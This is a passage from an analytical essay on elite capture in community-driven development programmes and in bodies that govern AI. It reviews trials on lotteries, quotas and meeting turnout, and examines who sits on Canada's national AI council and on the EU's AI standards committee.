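Money went mostly to the poorest and most politically active villages, but among equally poor villages, the more unequal ones were more likely to win funding. Labonne and Chase explain that elected leaders in unequal villages were more likely to override what residents wanted and to influence the competition so that their own village won.

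A donor might have concluded that the program was good for unequal villages by looking only at which villages got money, but would have seen capture by looking only at residents' preferences. Both conclusions could be partly right. Residents may be better off with a project they didn't choose than with none, so overriding their preferences proves elite control but not capture.

### A tarpaulin in Sierra Leone

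To test for capture, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, in *Reshaping Institutions*, had survey teams give a large plastic tarpaulin to each of 236 villages in Sierra Leone in 2009, after the country's CDD program had ended. Some of the villages had been in the program. A tarpaulin could be used to dry the village's grain or to patch someone's leaky roof. Five months later, the teams returned unannounced to find out who had used it.

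Nearly every village had put the tarpaulin to public use, and 57 percent of respondents said they had benefited from it directly. Villages in the program were no more likely than the others to put it to public use, according to a policy brief by Casey (2011). The program's work on open decision-making made no visible difference on this test, though there was little room for improvement.

The teams handed over the tarpaulin at an open meeting. Casey and colleagues suspect that more headmen might have kept it if the teams had given it to them quietly, which is sometimes how aid reaches a village.

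Cash is easier to hide than a tarpaulin. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, researchers gave villages $1,000 each for projects they chose, without holding meetings to encourage openness. On average, 15 percent of the money could not be accounted for, according to Shapland, van Paassen and Almekinders in *Employing the Elite Capture Critique to Legitimize Top-Down Control of Development Resources*. Villages that had been through a large community-driven development (CDD) program did no better than those that had not. Bad bookkeeping rather than theft may explain some of the missing money, and nobody knows how much of it went to elites. Still, the contrast with the tarpaulin suggests that capture depends heavily on whether other people can see what happens to a benefit.

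### Why large reviews found more capture

Broader reviews of participatory development are less reassuring. Mansuri and Rao (2004), in *Community-Based and -Driven Development*, found that participatory projects had not been especially good at reaching the poor. At the time, no study had established that participation caused any of the results credited to it.

In their 2013 review of almost 500 studies, Mansuri and Rao found that people who took part in civic activities tended to be richer, better educated, male and politically connected. The poor often benefited less, particularly in unequal and remote places. In *How can participatory development be improved?*, a summary for aid workers, they wrote that elite capture in participatory projects "is widespread."

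Capture can be widespread and still cause only small losses in each place, as it did in Indonesia's older programs. Some of the evidence in the reviews concerns elite control rather than capture. In Pakistan, for example, members of village organizations owned, on average, twice as much land as other villagers. Mansuri and Rao note that educated people with free time may represent a village well, but they found enough evidence of harm to reject the idea that elite domination is usually benign.

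The reviews also cover more kinds of places and benefits. In Bangladesh, a program was worse at reaching the poor in villages where land was more unequally divided. The Indonesian and Malawian studies looked at benefits for individual households, which neighbors can see, and at elites who were not much richer than other people. Capture should do the least damage under these conditions.

Casey notes that the programs studied in randomized trials are a highly selective subset, chosen partly for their prominence. Close supervision may have kept theft low in some of them. The World Bank was probably right to call the evidence on elite involvement "decidedly mixed," and to say that elites can help a project if there are checks on them.

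The trials and the reviews are therefore compatible. Capture seems to be common, but the losses it causes are often small where elites are nearly as poor as their neighbors and benefits are easy to see. The Indonesian estimate gives little reason to expect small losses where elites are much richer or money is easy to hide.

### Capture higher up the aid chain

Shapland and colleagues object to how donors and researchers use the idea of elite capture. They argue that this use justifies keeping international organizations in control of aid while ignoring how much of the money those organizations keep. Most of the 100 academic articles on elite capture that they examined were about local elites in poorer countries.

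By one calculation, only 47 percent of the budget of Sierra Leone's community-driven development (CDD) program went to communities as grants. In the first phase of the Congolese program, communities received 43 percent of the £30 million budget as grants, and the organizations running the program received the other 57 percent. Those organizations reported local misappropriation of only £21,251, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly £13 million in grants.

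Shapland and colleagues also question the standards researchers use. In Ecuador, researchers treated latrines and similar projects for poor households as the choice that favored the poor. By that standard, a village that preferred something everyone could use might look captured, even if most residents agreed with the choice. Villagers often see nothing wrong with what outsiders call capture. Some places also have little wealth to fight over. In 177 Senegalese villages, consumption or income was so evenly spread that researchers described households as "equally poor."

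The comparison with aid organizations is useful, but not all of their spending should be called capture. The 57 percent would include the salary of an engineer who keeps a bridge from collapsing as well as the cost of an unnecessary flight. Some of the money also paid for supervision that may have kept local theft low. Theft in villages is still harmful even if aid organizations waste money too. Shapland and colleagues acknowledge that villagers may accept capture because they have come to see the headman's power over them as legitimate.

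Capture in a village committee should be compared with losses under the alternative. West Bengal's councils distributed loans reasonably well, while officials above them shortchanged the neediest villages. The same comparison applies in AI governance. The risk that activists could take over a citizens' panel would not justify leaving the decision to a company with a larger stake in it.

### What researchers could measure in an AI body

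No one appears to have used these methods to measure capture in an AI oversight body. OpenAI's 2025 survey resembled preference matching, but it could not show whether the company's interests had prevailed over the public's.

The household method could be adapted to an advisory council. Researchers could collect every proposal from companies, charities and the public, ask independent reviewers to score each one without knowing who wrote it, and check whether the council adopted more of the insiders' proposals than of equally good ones from outsiders. It would be hard to agree on what counts as good, because there is no measure of a good AI rule comparable to consumption, which gave the Indonesian researchers a reasonable measure of poverty.

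Preference matching would suit a citizens' assembly better. Before the first briefing, organizers could record members' views and the positions of the companies and agencies involved, then check whether members moved toward those positions. A shift alone would not prove capture, because members are supposed to learn from experts. A randomized trial could help separate capture from learning. Some small groups could hear from a company's expert and others from an independent one, much as organizers in São Tomé and Príncipe randomly assigned discussion leaders. If the groups reached different conclusions from briefings on the same facts, the choice of expert would be influencing the result.

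A statistical method from aid targeting might also be useful where a panel ranks proposals. *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance* (Follett and Henderson, 2022) models how communities rank households by need, using characteristics such as household size and assets. The model also estimates how much a household's ties to the elite affect its rank, and can then remove that effect. An AI panel's rankings could be analyzed the same way, with ties to a developer in place of ties to the elite. But a proposal from someone with industry ties may rank highly because its author knows the subject, and the adjustment would remove that advantage too.

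The closest equivalent of the tarpaulin would be a small research budget that a panel could spend as it liked. Researchers could later check whether the panel had spent the money on questions its members raised or on ones insiders suggested. As in Sierra Leone, a panel that knew it was being watched might behave unusually well.

What AI rules cost and whom they protect would correspond to a project's location. Two panels might both recommend safety testing, but one version could apply to every large developer and the other exempt the company that hosted the panel. A survey that measured only support for safety testing would miss this difference, just as a survey about roads can miss whose house the road passes.

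The small number of AI governance bodies also makes capture hard to measure. Alatas and colleagues could compare 400 villages, but a country may hold only one national assembly on AI. Researchers would learn more by comparing small groups within an assembly, or many proposals before the same council, than by comparing one body with another.

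## Who gets a seat

A village can fill a committee by vote, quota, lottery or examination, or leave the choice to whoever already holds power. Economists have used random assignment to compare these methods in Afghanistan, India, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Sierra Leone. Governments and companies generally appoint the members of the AI councils that advise them.

### Elections in Afghanistan

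Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme set up elected councils in villages that already had rival authorities. Nearly every village had a *jirga* or *shura*, a council of family elders that settled disputes by consensus. Most also had a headman, usually a large landowner, who dealt with the central government. Women generally took no part in these institutions. The new councils were separate from the older bodies and had 16 members on average, half of whom had to be women.

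*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) reports that members of the existing elite won about 40 percent of council seats and 70 percent of council head posts. Council members were still younger and better educated, on average, than customary leaders. The elite's shares of seats and head posts measure elite control rather than capture, since villagers may have chosen an elder because he knew how to handle officials.

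Voters had little power over the council after the election. The rules called for a new vote every four years, but the program did not help villages hold one, and villagers probably expected only a single grant, so a member who favored his relatives had little reason to fear losing his seat.

The researchers also randomized the election rules. In some villages, each cluster of families chose one man and one woman, while in the others the whole village chose all the members. Colhoun notes in *Electoral Rules in Afghanistan* that voters may have to choose between the best-qualified candidate and the one whose views are closest to their own. In *Electoral Rules and Political Selection* (2016), Beath, Christia, Egorov and Enikolopov argue that cluster elections push voters toward candidates with more extreme views, even when those candidates are less competent.

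Their argument rests on bargaining. In an invented example, three clusters disagree about where to put a well along a road that runs from point 0 to point 10. They want it at 4, 6 and 8, and the council settles on the average of its members' positions. If each cluster sends someone who shares its view, the well goes at 6. If the cluster at 4 instead sends someone who insists on 0, the well goes at 4.7, much closer to its houses. The cluster at 8 can respond by sending someone who insists on 10, which moves the well back to 5.3. The well still ends up near the middle, but two of the three clusters have chosen their members for being stubborn.

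In a village-wide election, candidates need votes from several clusters, so an extreme position is less of an advantage and competence counts for more. The trial's results fit this theory, since members elected by the whole village were better educated and had less extreme preferences.

But better-educated councils did not necessarily protect villages from the elite. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov found in *Elite Capture of Local Institutions* that elites substantially influenced which projects were chosen only in villages that elected the council village-wide and let it decide after a consultation meeting. This is possibly because a village-wide race favors people everyone already knows, such as landowners, while a cluster can elect a neighbor.

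An AI council on which industry, unions and charities each chose their own representatives would resemble a council elected by clusters. It would probably attract determined advocates and have more trouble agreeing. The Afghan results suggest both may be worth accepting when the council itself has the final say.

### Seats reserved for women

Since the mid-1990s, India has reserved a third of village council headships for women, and states have chosen the councils at random. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Chattopadhyay and Duflo used the requests and complaints that men and women had brought to the councils to infer what each group wanted.

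In both states, women raised the issue of drinking water more often than men did, and councils whose headship was reserved for a woman invested more in it. Women raised roads more often than men in West Bengal but less often in Rajasthan, and the reserved councils invested more in roads in West Bengal and less in Rajasthan. The difference on roads is strong evidence that the women who led these councils were responding to what local women wanted, because a general preference for roads among female leaders could not explain both results.

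An aid organization in the Democratic Republic of Congo set up committees in 661 villages to oversee its program's spending, and required half of them, chosen at random, to have as many women as men. The rule raised women's share of the seats from 31 to 47 percent. In *Gender quotas in development programming*, Van der Windt, Humphreys and Sanchez de la Sierra (2018) looked for effects on the projects that villages chose, on decisions in a later project in 105 villages, and on citizens' attitudes, and found no evidence that the rule had empowered women.

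Several differences might explain the contrast. The Indian rule gave women the most powerful post on a permanent council, in places where very few had held it before. The Congolese rule added women to a committee that was already nearly a third female. That committee supervised one program's money and may have had little say over what the village chose to build. Congolese men and women may also have wanted much the same projects, in which case changing the membership would not have changed the choices.

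No trial has separated these explanations. The most likely one seems to be that the posts had little power, since a group with 47 percent of the seats should be able to influence a committee that makes real choices. If so, reserving seats does little good when the body makes few real decisions.

Afghanistan's program also required women's participation. *Empowering Women through Development Aid* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) found that women in program villages moved about more freely and were more likely to earn income. But the program did not change who made decisions within families or what people thought about women's general role in society. The trial compared villages with the whole program to villages with none of it, so the gains might have come from the grants rather than from women's seats.

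Reserving seats for women does not keep out the elite, because a headman's wife or sister qualifies. These studies tested whether women gained influence, and a quota could achieve that while leaving the poor no better off. A seat reserved for civil society on an AI council would have the same weakness if it went to a charity funded by an AI developer.

### Managers chosen by lottery or by test

A village can also keep its most powerful people from managing a project. Duchoslav (2013), in *Limiting Elite Capture in Community Driven Development*, studied an experiment of this kind in 56 villages around a rainforest park in Sierra Leone. Each village was entitled to about $575 in support, mostly building materials, and held a meeting to choose a project such as a latrine or a guest house. The researchers waited until after the meeting to decide, at random, who would manage the project. The chief,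 the youth leader and the women's leader managed it in 30 villages, and three heads of household drawn by lottery managed it in the other 26.

Managers could ask for some of the support in cash, officially to pay for labor. The fieldworkers reported that people generally understood this cash to be a tax that went to the chief, so Duchoslav used it as a measure of capture. An engineer later estimated the value of the materials in each finished or half-finished building.

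| | Chief in charge | Lottery committee in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 30 | 26 |
| Villages that asked for cash | 7 | 2 |
| Average cash, as a share of project value | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Average share of materials missing, started projects only | 63% | 45% |
| Projects never started | 7 | 12 |
| Average share of materials missing, all projects | 71% | 70% |

The lottery committees asked for an average of $14 less cash per village than the chiefs did, and fewer materials went missing from the projects they started. But nearly half of the committees never started their projects, compared with less than a quarter of the chiefs. If an unstarted project counts as missing all its materials, as it does in the last row, the committees' advantage on missing materials disappears.

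Duchoslav argues that the committees were not worse managers, because the gap in unstarted projects disappears after adjusting for differences between the villages, such as their size and how much residents trusted the chief. But missing data left only 35 villages in the comparable analysis of cash, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. The unadjusted gap in unstarted projects also has about as much statistical support as the gap in cash, so it would be odd to accept one and dismiss the other.

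The lottery probably reduced what chiefs took, but it is unclear whether more got built. The evidence for the reduction comes from only nine villages that asked for cash. Chiefs whom villagers respected more also asked for more, and Duchoslav points out that residents may have regarded the money as fair pay for organizing the work.

A lottery ignores ability, which matters when the job is technical. *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) tested a way of choosing managers by skill in 236 villages in Sierra Leone. In 2016, local governments there offered $2,500 grants for the twenty best proposals for small building projects. Each three-page proposal included a budget, and councillors ranked the proposals without knowing which villages had sent them.

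In every village, residents at a public meeting nominated people with suitable skills, and a written test helped identify the most capable. In some randomly chosen villages, the field team then publicly encouraged the community to put these people in charge of its proposal. Some of them also received training in project management.

Villages whose chiefs were publicly encouraged to hand the work to capable residents wrote better proposals and won more grants than villages that left the job to the chief as usual. Training improved the results further. Villages that had been through the country's long community-driven development (CDD) program did no better than those that had not, although the program cost roughly ten times as much as choosing managers by skill. Chiefs seldom handed the work to more capable residents on their own, even though a grant could have benefited them too. Many were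 willing to do so after seeing objective evidence of who was capable and being publicly encouraged to delegate.

This trial measured performance in a grant competition rather than capture. The number of grants was fixed, so if every village had chosen its manager by skill, the proposals would have improved but no more villages would have won. Casey and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the buildings that chiefs produced and those that skilled managers produced, but so few projects won funding that the comparison could have missed a sizable difference.

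The result may not carry over to AI, because skill and power belonged to different people in Sierra Leone. In 1985, 71 percent of the population had never been to school. By 2016 the chiefs were mostly old men with little education, while many younger residents could read, write and draw up a budget. Choosing by skill therefore moved the work away from the elite. In AI, many of the people with the most technical skill work for developers, used to work for them or own shares in them, so a written test for an AI oversight panel might fill it with people who have ties to developers.

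### Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence

In October 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed a council to advise on the government's AI strategy. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises "independent, practical advice" and lists 13 members, one of them ex officio, without their affiliations. The technology news site BetaKit gives most of the affiliations in *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026), and BNN Bloomberg adds a few more in *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory council* (2026).

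The share of members with ties to industry depends on what counts as a tie:

| Kind of tie | Members it adds | Running total, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Founded a technology company or an investment firm with an AI fund | Ajay Agrawal, Sanja Fidler, Jordan Jacobs, Michelle Zatlyn | 4 (31%) |
| Works for another investment or consulting firm | John Graham, Eric Lamarre | 6 (46%) |
| Used to work in banking or venture capital | Louis Vachon, Patrick Pichette | 8 (62%) |

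The strictest of these definitions is the most useful for judging capture, because those four members could gain directly from policies that help AI companies grow. A wider definition also includes people whose interests are less clear. Graham, for example, runs the fund that invests Canadians' public pensions and holds stakes across the whole economy.

Three of the remaining five members come from research: Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who now works on safety; Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies AI governance; and Valérie Pisano, who heads the research institute Mila. The other two come from government. Jody Thomas is a former national security adviser, and Senator Thomas Pitfield used to be Carney's principal secretary. Pichette has a government tie as well as a business one, since he now runs the federal agency for digital transformation. So the council also has government insiders,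 people close to the government that appointed them and that will itself use AI.

In *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, an open letter published the same month, campaigners at AI by All object that the council has many members from government, universities, business and AI research but no seats set aside for civil society, Indigenous peoples, labor, disabled people or young people.

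The official list supports this, but the announcement reserves no seats for any group, including industry, so the absence of a reserved seat proves little by itself. The stronger evidence is that none of the 13, as the press describes them, comes from a union, an Indigenous organization or a community group. Bengio and Pisano both lead nonprofits, and a generous definition of civil society would include them, but neither nonprofit exists to represent people affected by AI.

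Other Canadian bodies might fill the gap. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, says the new council will work alongside an advisory council dating from 2019 and a separate group that advises on AI safety. But when the same people are appointed, the same views can carry over from one body to the next. Agrawal and Pichette both helped shape the AI strategy as members of the task force that advised on it, and they now help advise on how to revise it. On the task force, Pichette advised that Canada should aim to become the world's cheapest provider of safe data centers.

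The campaigners want permanent representation for the missing groups, but the evidence on reserved seats supports this only modestly. The council advises ministers, who remain responsible for decisions, so it looks more like the Congolese committees than the Indian headships. An extra seat or two could still matter if the new members brought information that no current member has.

### The European standards committee

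Membership matters more on a body whose work has legal force. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC, writes technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally accepts a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The committee can therefore influence what vague legal phrases, such as "appropriate" human oversight, require in practice.

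The formal members are national standards bodies, which send experts to do the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 percent of the 143 experts it identified worked for companies or consultancies. This figure is harder to check than the Canadian one because CEN and CENELEC publish the names of the national bodies but not the experts.

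Even an accurate count would measure influence only roughly. National bodies cast the formal votes, so a company with employees in several delegations may have more power than its headcount suggests. Consultants are also hard to classify, since one might work for a developer one year and a regulator the next. But a committee that helps determine what the law requires has less excuse than an advisory council for not telling the public who sits on it, and publishing each expert's employer would take little work.

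### The case for a lottery

Sortition fills seats by lot, so nobody picks the members. The main argument for it is that a random draw is unlikely to give a small group a majority. In the Indonesian villages where researchers studied cash grants, formal leaders' families were 15 percent of the population. A three-person committee drawn at random from that population would have a majority from leaders' families about 6 percent of the time, and a large panel would almost never have one.

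Random selection is even more likely to keep insiders out where they are rare. If one adult in a thousand works for an AI developer or has close ties to one, a random panel of 60 people, the size of Belgium's assembly on AI, would have a 6 percent chance of including at least one of them. Insiders also cannot build relationships with future members in advance, because nobody knows who will be selected. Members do not need campaign money and do not have to seek reelection.

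Real lotteries work less well because most people who are invited decline. If insiders were ten times as likely as everyone else to accept, the chance that the panel included at least one would rise from 6 to 45 percent. Organizers usually correct for such imbalances by matching the panel to the population on traits such as age, sex and education. They seldom match it on ties to the industry under discussion, though they could ask volunteers about such ties and exclude those who have them.

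DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that AI governance should rest on random selection and deliberation so that a narrow elite does not decide the technology's direction. The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* goes further, claiming that random selection "shields against capture." It cites ten European citizens' panels with about 2,000 participants in total. Those panels are good evidence that randomly chosen Europeans can deliberate across borders and languages. But the essay does not compare them with elected or appointed bodies, so they do not show that a lottery prevents capture. The Sierra Leone experiment did make such a comparison, with mixed results.

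The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed using sortition on the largest possible scale. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early version of the case. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), sets out a plan with three tiers:

- AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months.
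- People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly, which could approve the text, amend it or replace it.

The plan starts with the companies because Landemore thinks there may be too little time for anything slower, and no government or international body can reach as many people. The United Nations would convene the final assembly, partly so that a process started by technology companies "does not end as one owned by them." The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners still invoke.

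A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) gave a different reason for a global assembly. It compares the race among AI developers to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. Similarly, a developer or a country might prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because it does not trust its rivals.

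If that is the right model, the players need assurance more than force. Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness every side finds credible. Developers have promised outside evaluators more access, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators when the developers engage them and set the risk limits they apply. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

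The argument is weaker if the stag hunt is the wrong model. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from winning the race might choose to race even if it trusted everyone else to cooperate, and no witness would change its mind. It is also unclear why Washington and Beijing would trust an assembly of ordinary people on a technical question such as whether a laboratory has secretly trained a larger model. An assembly seems better suited to deciding what the limits should be than to checking that everyone has followed them.

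### What the organizer still controls

A lottery takes away the power to choose members, but its organizer still defines the pool of people who can be drawn and decides which traits the panel must match. In Sierra Leone, the pool consisted of heads of household, so most adults could not be drawn. A global assembly would face harder choices. Giving every country the same number of seats would favor small countries, while allocating seats by population would give more than a third to India and China.

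After the draw, the organizer usually chooses who briefs the members. This gives the organizer more influence over a lottery panel than over a council of experts, who can more easily tell when a briefing is one-sided. In the terms of Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, a lottery stops the lobby from buying seats but fills them with the uninformed people the lobby can most easily sway. Whether members speak up, and whether anyone listens, depends on how the organizer runs the meetings.

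Landemore accepts part of this objection. Landemore writes that if one company's model turned the public's answers into a draft, the text, the process and the reasons given for it would all trace back to "the same interested party." Several models in dialogue might leave a better record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control the models. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 AI models, many of which held more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed. The later tiers of the plan are meant to correct such distortions, but they would start from a draft written by the companies' systems.

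A 2023 OpenAI program gives another reason for caution. It funded ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input on AI. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on the program, complains that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. The UN would be a more neutral organizer, but its members are national governments, and the September proposal calls for independence from them.

Organizers can give up some of this influence. One institution could run the lottery while another set the question and funded the panel. Members could call their own witnesses, and experts with opposing interests could jointly nominate the briefers. The panel could also get skilled technical help without giving insiders a vote by hiring its own staff through an open test, as in Sierra Leone, and excluding anyone who had recently worked for a developer.

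## Who attends, who speaks and who is heard

A reserved seat or an open invitation gives people influence only if they come to the meeting, speak at it and get a response from whoever decides. People drop out at each step. Charities, governments and donors have tried to keep them involved and generally found it easier to raise attendance than influence.

### Filling the meetings in Kenya

In the 2000s, Kenya required its local councils to consult residents every year about public works. Each ward held an open meeting, and its priorities were the two projects that residents requested most often. Council engineers could reject a project as unfeasible. Officials then had to explain any changes at a council-wide meeting before the councillors voted on a final list.

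*Mobilization, Participatory Planning Institutions, and Elite Capture* (Sheely, 2014) tested whether higher turnout at a meeting would make a council follow residents' wishes more closely. The 2009 experiment covered 14 wards of Laikipia, a rural area in north-central Kenya. Sheely paired the wards by ethnic mix and past contact with SAFI, a waste-management charity that Sheely had helped start. In one randomly chosen ward of each pair, SAFI ran a campaign in the three days before the meeting. Each of its local workers urged 30 households to attend and to ask for trash bins, latrines and a paid cleaner.

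| | Wards without the campaign | Wards with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Average attendance | 42 | 82 |
| Average number of speakers | 29 | 62 |
| Top-two requests that the council funded, out of 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Wards where the council funded only one project | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Attendance nearly doubled and the meetings ran more than an hour longer, but the council was no more likely to fund what residents had asked for. Only two wards, one in each group, got both of their top choices in the order they had chosen.

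The campaign may have changed how the council departed from residents' wishes. In the wards without a campaign, the council always funded two projects but often replaced or reordered the residents' choices. In three of the campaign wards, it funded only one. Sheely suggests officials were adapting to the larger audience. They can blame a missing project on a tight budget and promise it for next year, but a project nobody requested is harder to explain.

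The evidence for this shift is thin. Each of the three wards belonged to a different pair, so if the campaign had no effect, all three would still fall on the campaign side one time in eight. That is a much weaker result than Sheely reports. Sheely also found that the council put projects out of order less often in the campaign wards, but the study's ward-by-ward list shows that the residents' first choice lost its place in four of the seven wards in each group.

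Sheely calls the council's changes elite capture, but they are better evidence of elite control than of capture, since the experiment did not measure whether residents were worse off. The engineers may have had good reasons for some changes, but officials never had to explain those reasons. When SAFI's observers arrived for the council-wide meeting, staff said that too few citizens had come and that the council would reschedule. A week later, staff told the observers that the meeting had already taken place and the council had approved the list.

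SAFI gained little from the people it brought to meetings. Residents put waste management among their top two choices in only one ward, and the council there funded the other project. People who came at SAFI's urging mostly asked for what they themselves wanted, such as roads, water and schools. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a campaign group could pack a public meeting, though Sheely notes that a group with a more popular cause might have done better.

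### Who speaks

Many people who attend a meeting say nothing. To see who speaks, researchers in Sierra Leone offered villages a choice of gifts, bags of salt or a crate of batteries, and discreetly watched them decide. In villages outside the country's CDD program, Casey reports, about 20 women attended the typical meeting and only two of them spoke. Men spoke twice as often as women. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, researchers found that 71 percent of the people who commented at the meetings introducing the $1,000 village grants were men.

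The CDD programs in both countries had promoted women's participation, but women in program villages were no more likely than other women to attend or speak at these meetings. Program villages were also no more likely to take a vote, and their chiefs were just as likely to dominate the discussion. Villagers seem to have followed the programs' rules while funding depended on it, then returned to their usual practices.

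Higher attendance by women does not necessarily bring them more benefits. In Indonesia's national CDD program, women made up 48 percent of those at project meetings. Household consumption rose in the areas the program served, but Casey reports no gain for households headed by women, which the program had specifically aimed to help.

### Who gets an answer in Indian village assemblies

Since the 1990s, India has expected every village to hold an assembly at least twice a year to discuss its priorities for public works. Ban, Jha and Rao (2012), in *Who Has Voice in a Deliberative Democracy?*, analyzed transcripts of 127 assemblies in four southern states. They had also asked 2,488 households in these villages to name the village's most pressing problem, so they could check whose problems came up in the assemblies.

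Officials did 66 percent of the talking, but they spent some of that time on other people's concerns, so the figure alone doesn't establish elite control. A household's main problem was most likely to come up when about half the village shared it. Problems that mattered to only a few households came up less often, as did problems that nearly everyone agreed on, perhaps because there was less to argue about.

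Landowners had a small advantage. Owning about ten more acres made a household's concern more likely to come up, by roughly as much as if another tenth of the village shared it. Ban and colleagues conclude that elites had not taken over the assemblies. That seems right for the choice of topics, but landowners tended to have the same priorities as their neighbors, mainly roads and water, so even an assembly that landowners dominated might have looked fairly representative.

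Raising a topic also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In one assembly in Tamil Nadu, residents asked for paved roads, a water tank, drains, a school and a television room. The village president thanked everyone for coming and closed the meeting. In another, in Karnataka, residents complained that the doctor at the local health center was never there. The president gave the health staff a month to improve, asked council members to check on them, and promised serious action if nothing changed. Ban and colleagues use the two meetings to illustrate how much harder it is to agree in a village with many castes, like the first. The Karnataka residents also had the advantage of making only one complaint.

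In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) used automated text analysis to study who gets a reply in Indian village assemblies. They found that the assemblies gave citizens real opportunities to challenge officials and demand information, but women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or receive a relevant response from officials. Women were more likely to be heard in villages where the presidency was reserved for a woman.

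Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy also studied the Pudhu Vaazhvu Project, a development program in rural Tamil Nadu. *Unheard Voices* compares assemblies in program villages with those in similar villages outside the program. More women attended in the program villages, and women there were more likely to speak and spoke for longer. However, the study found no evidence that women had more influence over the agenda or got more relevant replies from officials.

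The program was not assigned at random, so its villages may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed. Still, the two studies together suggest that women gain more from having a woman lead the village council than from having more women in the audience. This fits the earlier evidence on reserved seats.

### What facilitation achieves and what it costs

*The Anatomy of Failure* (Rao, Ananthpur and Malik, 2017) describes a randomized trial of facilitation and citizenship training in Karnataka. On average, the program had no measurable effect. The study's ethnographers, who observed a sample of the villages over four years, saw some subtle changes that the surveys had missed, but they traced the overall failure to uneven facilitation, weak support from higher officials and entrenched inequality.

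Casey compares participation to a tax on poor people's time, because the hours they spend choosing, planning and supervising a project are taken from other activities. Programs often insist that the poorest and most marginalized people take part, which makes the tax regressive. Many programs also expect households to contribute money or labor to construction.

Long meetings may not produce better decisions. When Indonesian villagers met to rank their neighbors by poverty, their rankings became less accurate as the meeting went on, presumably because people were tired.

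The main reply to Casey's argument is that people value having a say. In another Indonesian experiment, Olken had some villages choose their projects by direct vote, with about 800 voters on average, instead of at a meeting of about 48 representatives. The vote made little difference to the kind of project chosen, but residents of the voting villages were much more satisfied with the result, thought the choice fairer and expected to benefit more. Villagers in Afghanistan who voted on their projects also viewed the local economy and politics more favorably at first, though the difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

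These results do not fully answer Casey, because casting a ballot takes far less time than sitting through months of meetings. They are better evidence for giving many people a brief say than for asking a few poor people to attend every meeting. Casey acknowledges that nobody knows how much participation a program needs to keep the benefits of local control.

### Whom AI projects recruit

AI developers who want outside participation face the same problem of getting people to take part. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 projects that involved outsiders in designing or developing AI systems, and interviewed five researchers who had run such projects. Most of the 37 recruited either a system's future users or people who created and labeled its data. Those groups can leave out people the system will affect. For example, one project built a tool for health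 workers but did not recruit patients.

The developers and researchers usually chose whom to approach, mostly through established organizations. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. One worried that this meant "talking to the same people with the same interests," and so often contacted strangers instead. Strangers are hard to recruit, though, and another interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a single collaboration. A third left out a relevant group because approvals and other logistics could have added years to the work, and regretted it.

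An AI researcher with a deadline and a village official who controls the invitations can both end up with a room full of people they already know, even if neither has bad intentions.

Participation in these projects also imposed something like Casey's tax. Community organizations had to find staff time for meetings and testing, and the researchers struggled to raise money to pay them. Three of the five interviewees said their nonprofit partners were no longer using the algorithms they had built together. Some partners gained in other ways, such as receiving funding or learning more about AI.

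Kim and colleagues found their interviewees through their own networks and did not interview any community groups, so those partners might describe the projects differently. The projects also built AI systems rather than overseeing them. An oversight panel would probably find it harder to recruit people because it has no useful tool to offer them in return.

### Access to the EU's code of practice

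Participants in the same process can have very different access to the people who write the final text. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, sets out how developers of large models can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the drafts and attend large plenary meetings. The European Commission also invited the model developers to separate workshops with the experts, explaining that the code was mainly meant for these companies.

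That is a reasonable argument for consulting developers, who know best whether a proposed test of their models is practical, but a weaker one for consulting them separately. A plenary with hundreds of people resembles a crowded ward meeting in Laikipia, where many can speak but few can follow up on the answers they get. In a small workshop, a company can explain its objection, hear the drafter's reply and suggest new wording.

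To find out whether the companies captured the code, researchers would have to compare successive drafts with what each side requested. The Commission could make this easier, and reduce the developers' advantage, by publishing full minutes of private workshops and letting a few outside experts attend.

### Whose evidence reaches American regulators

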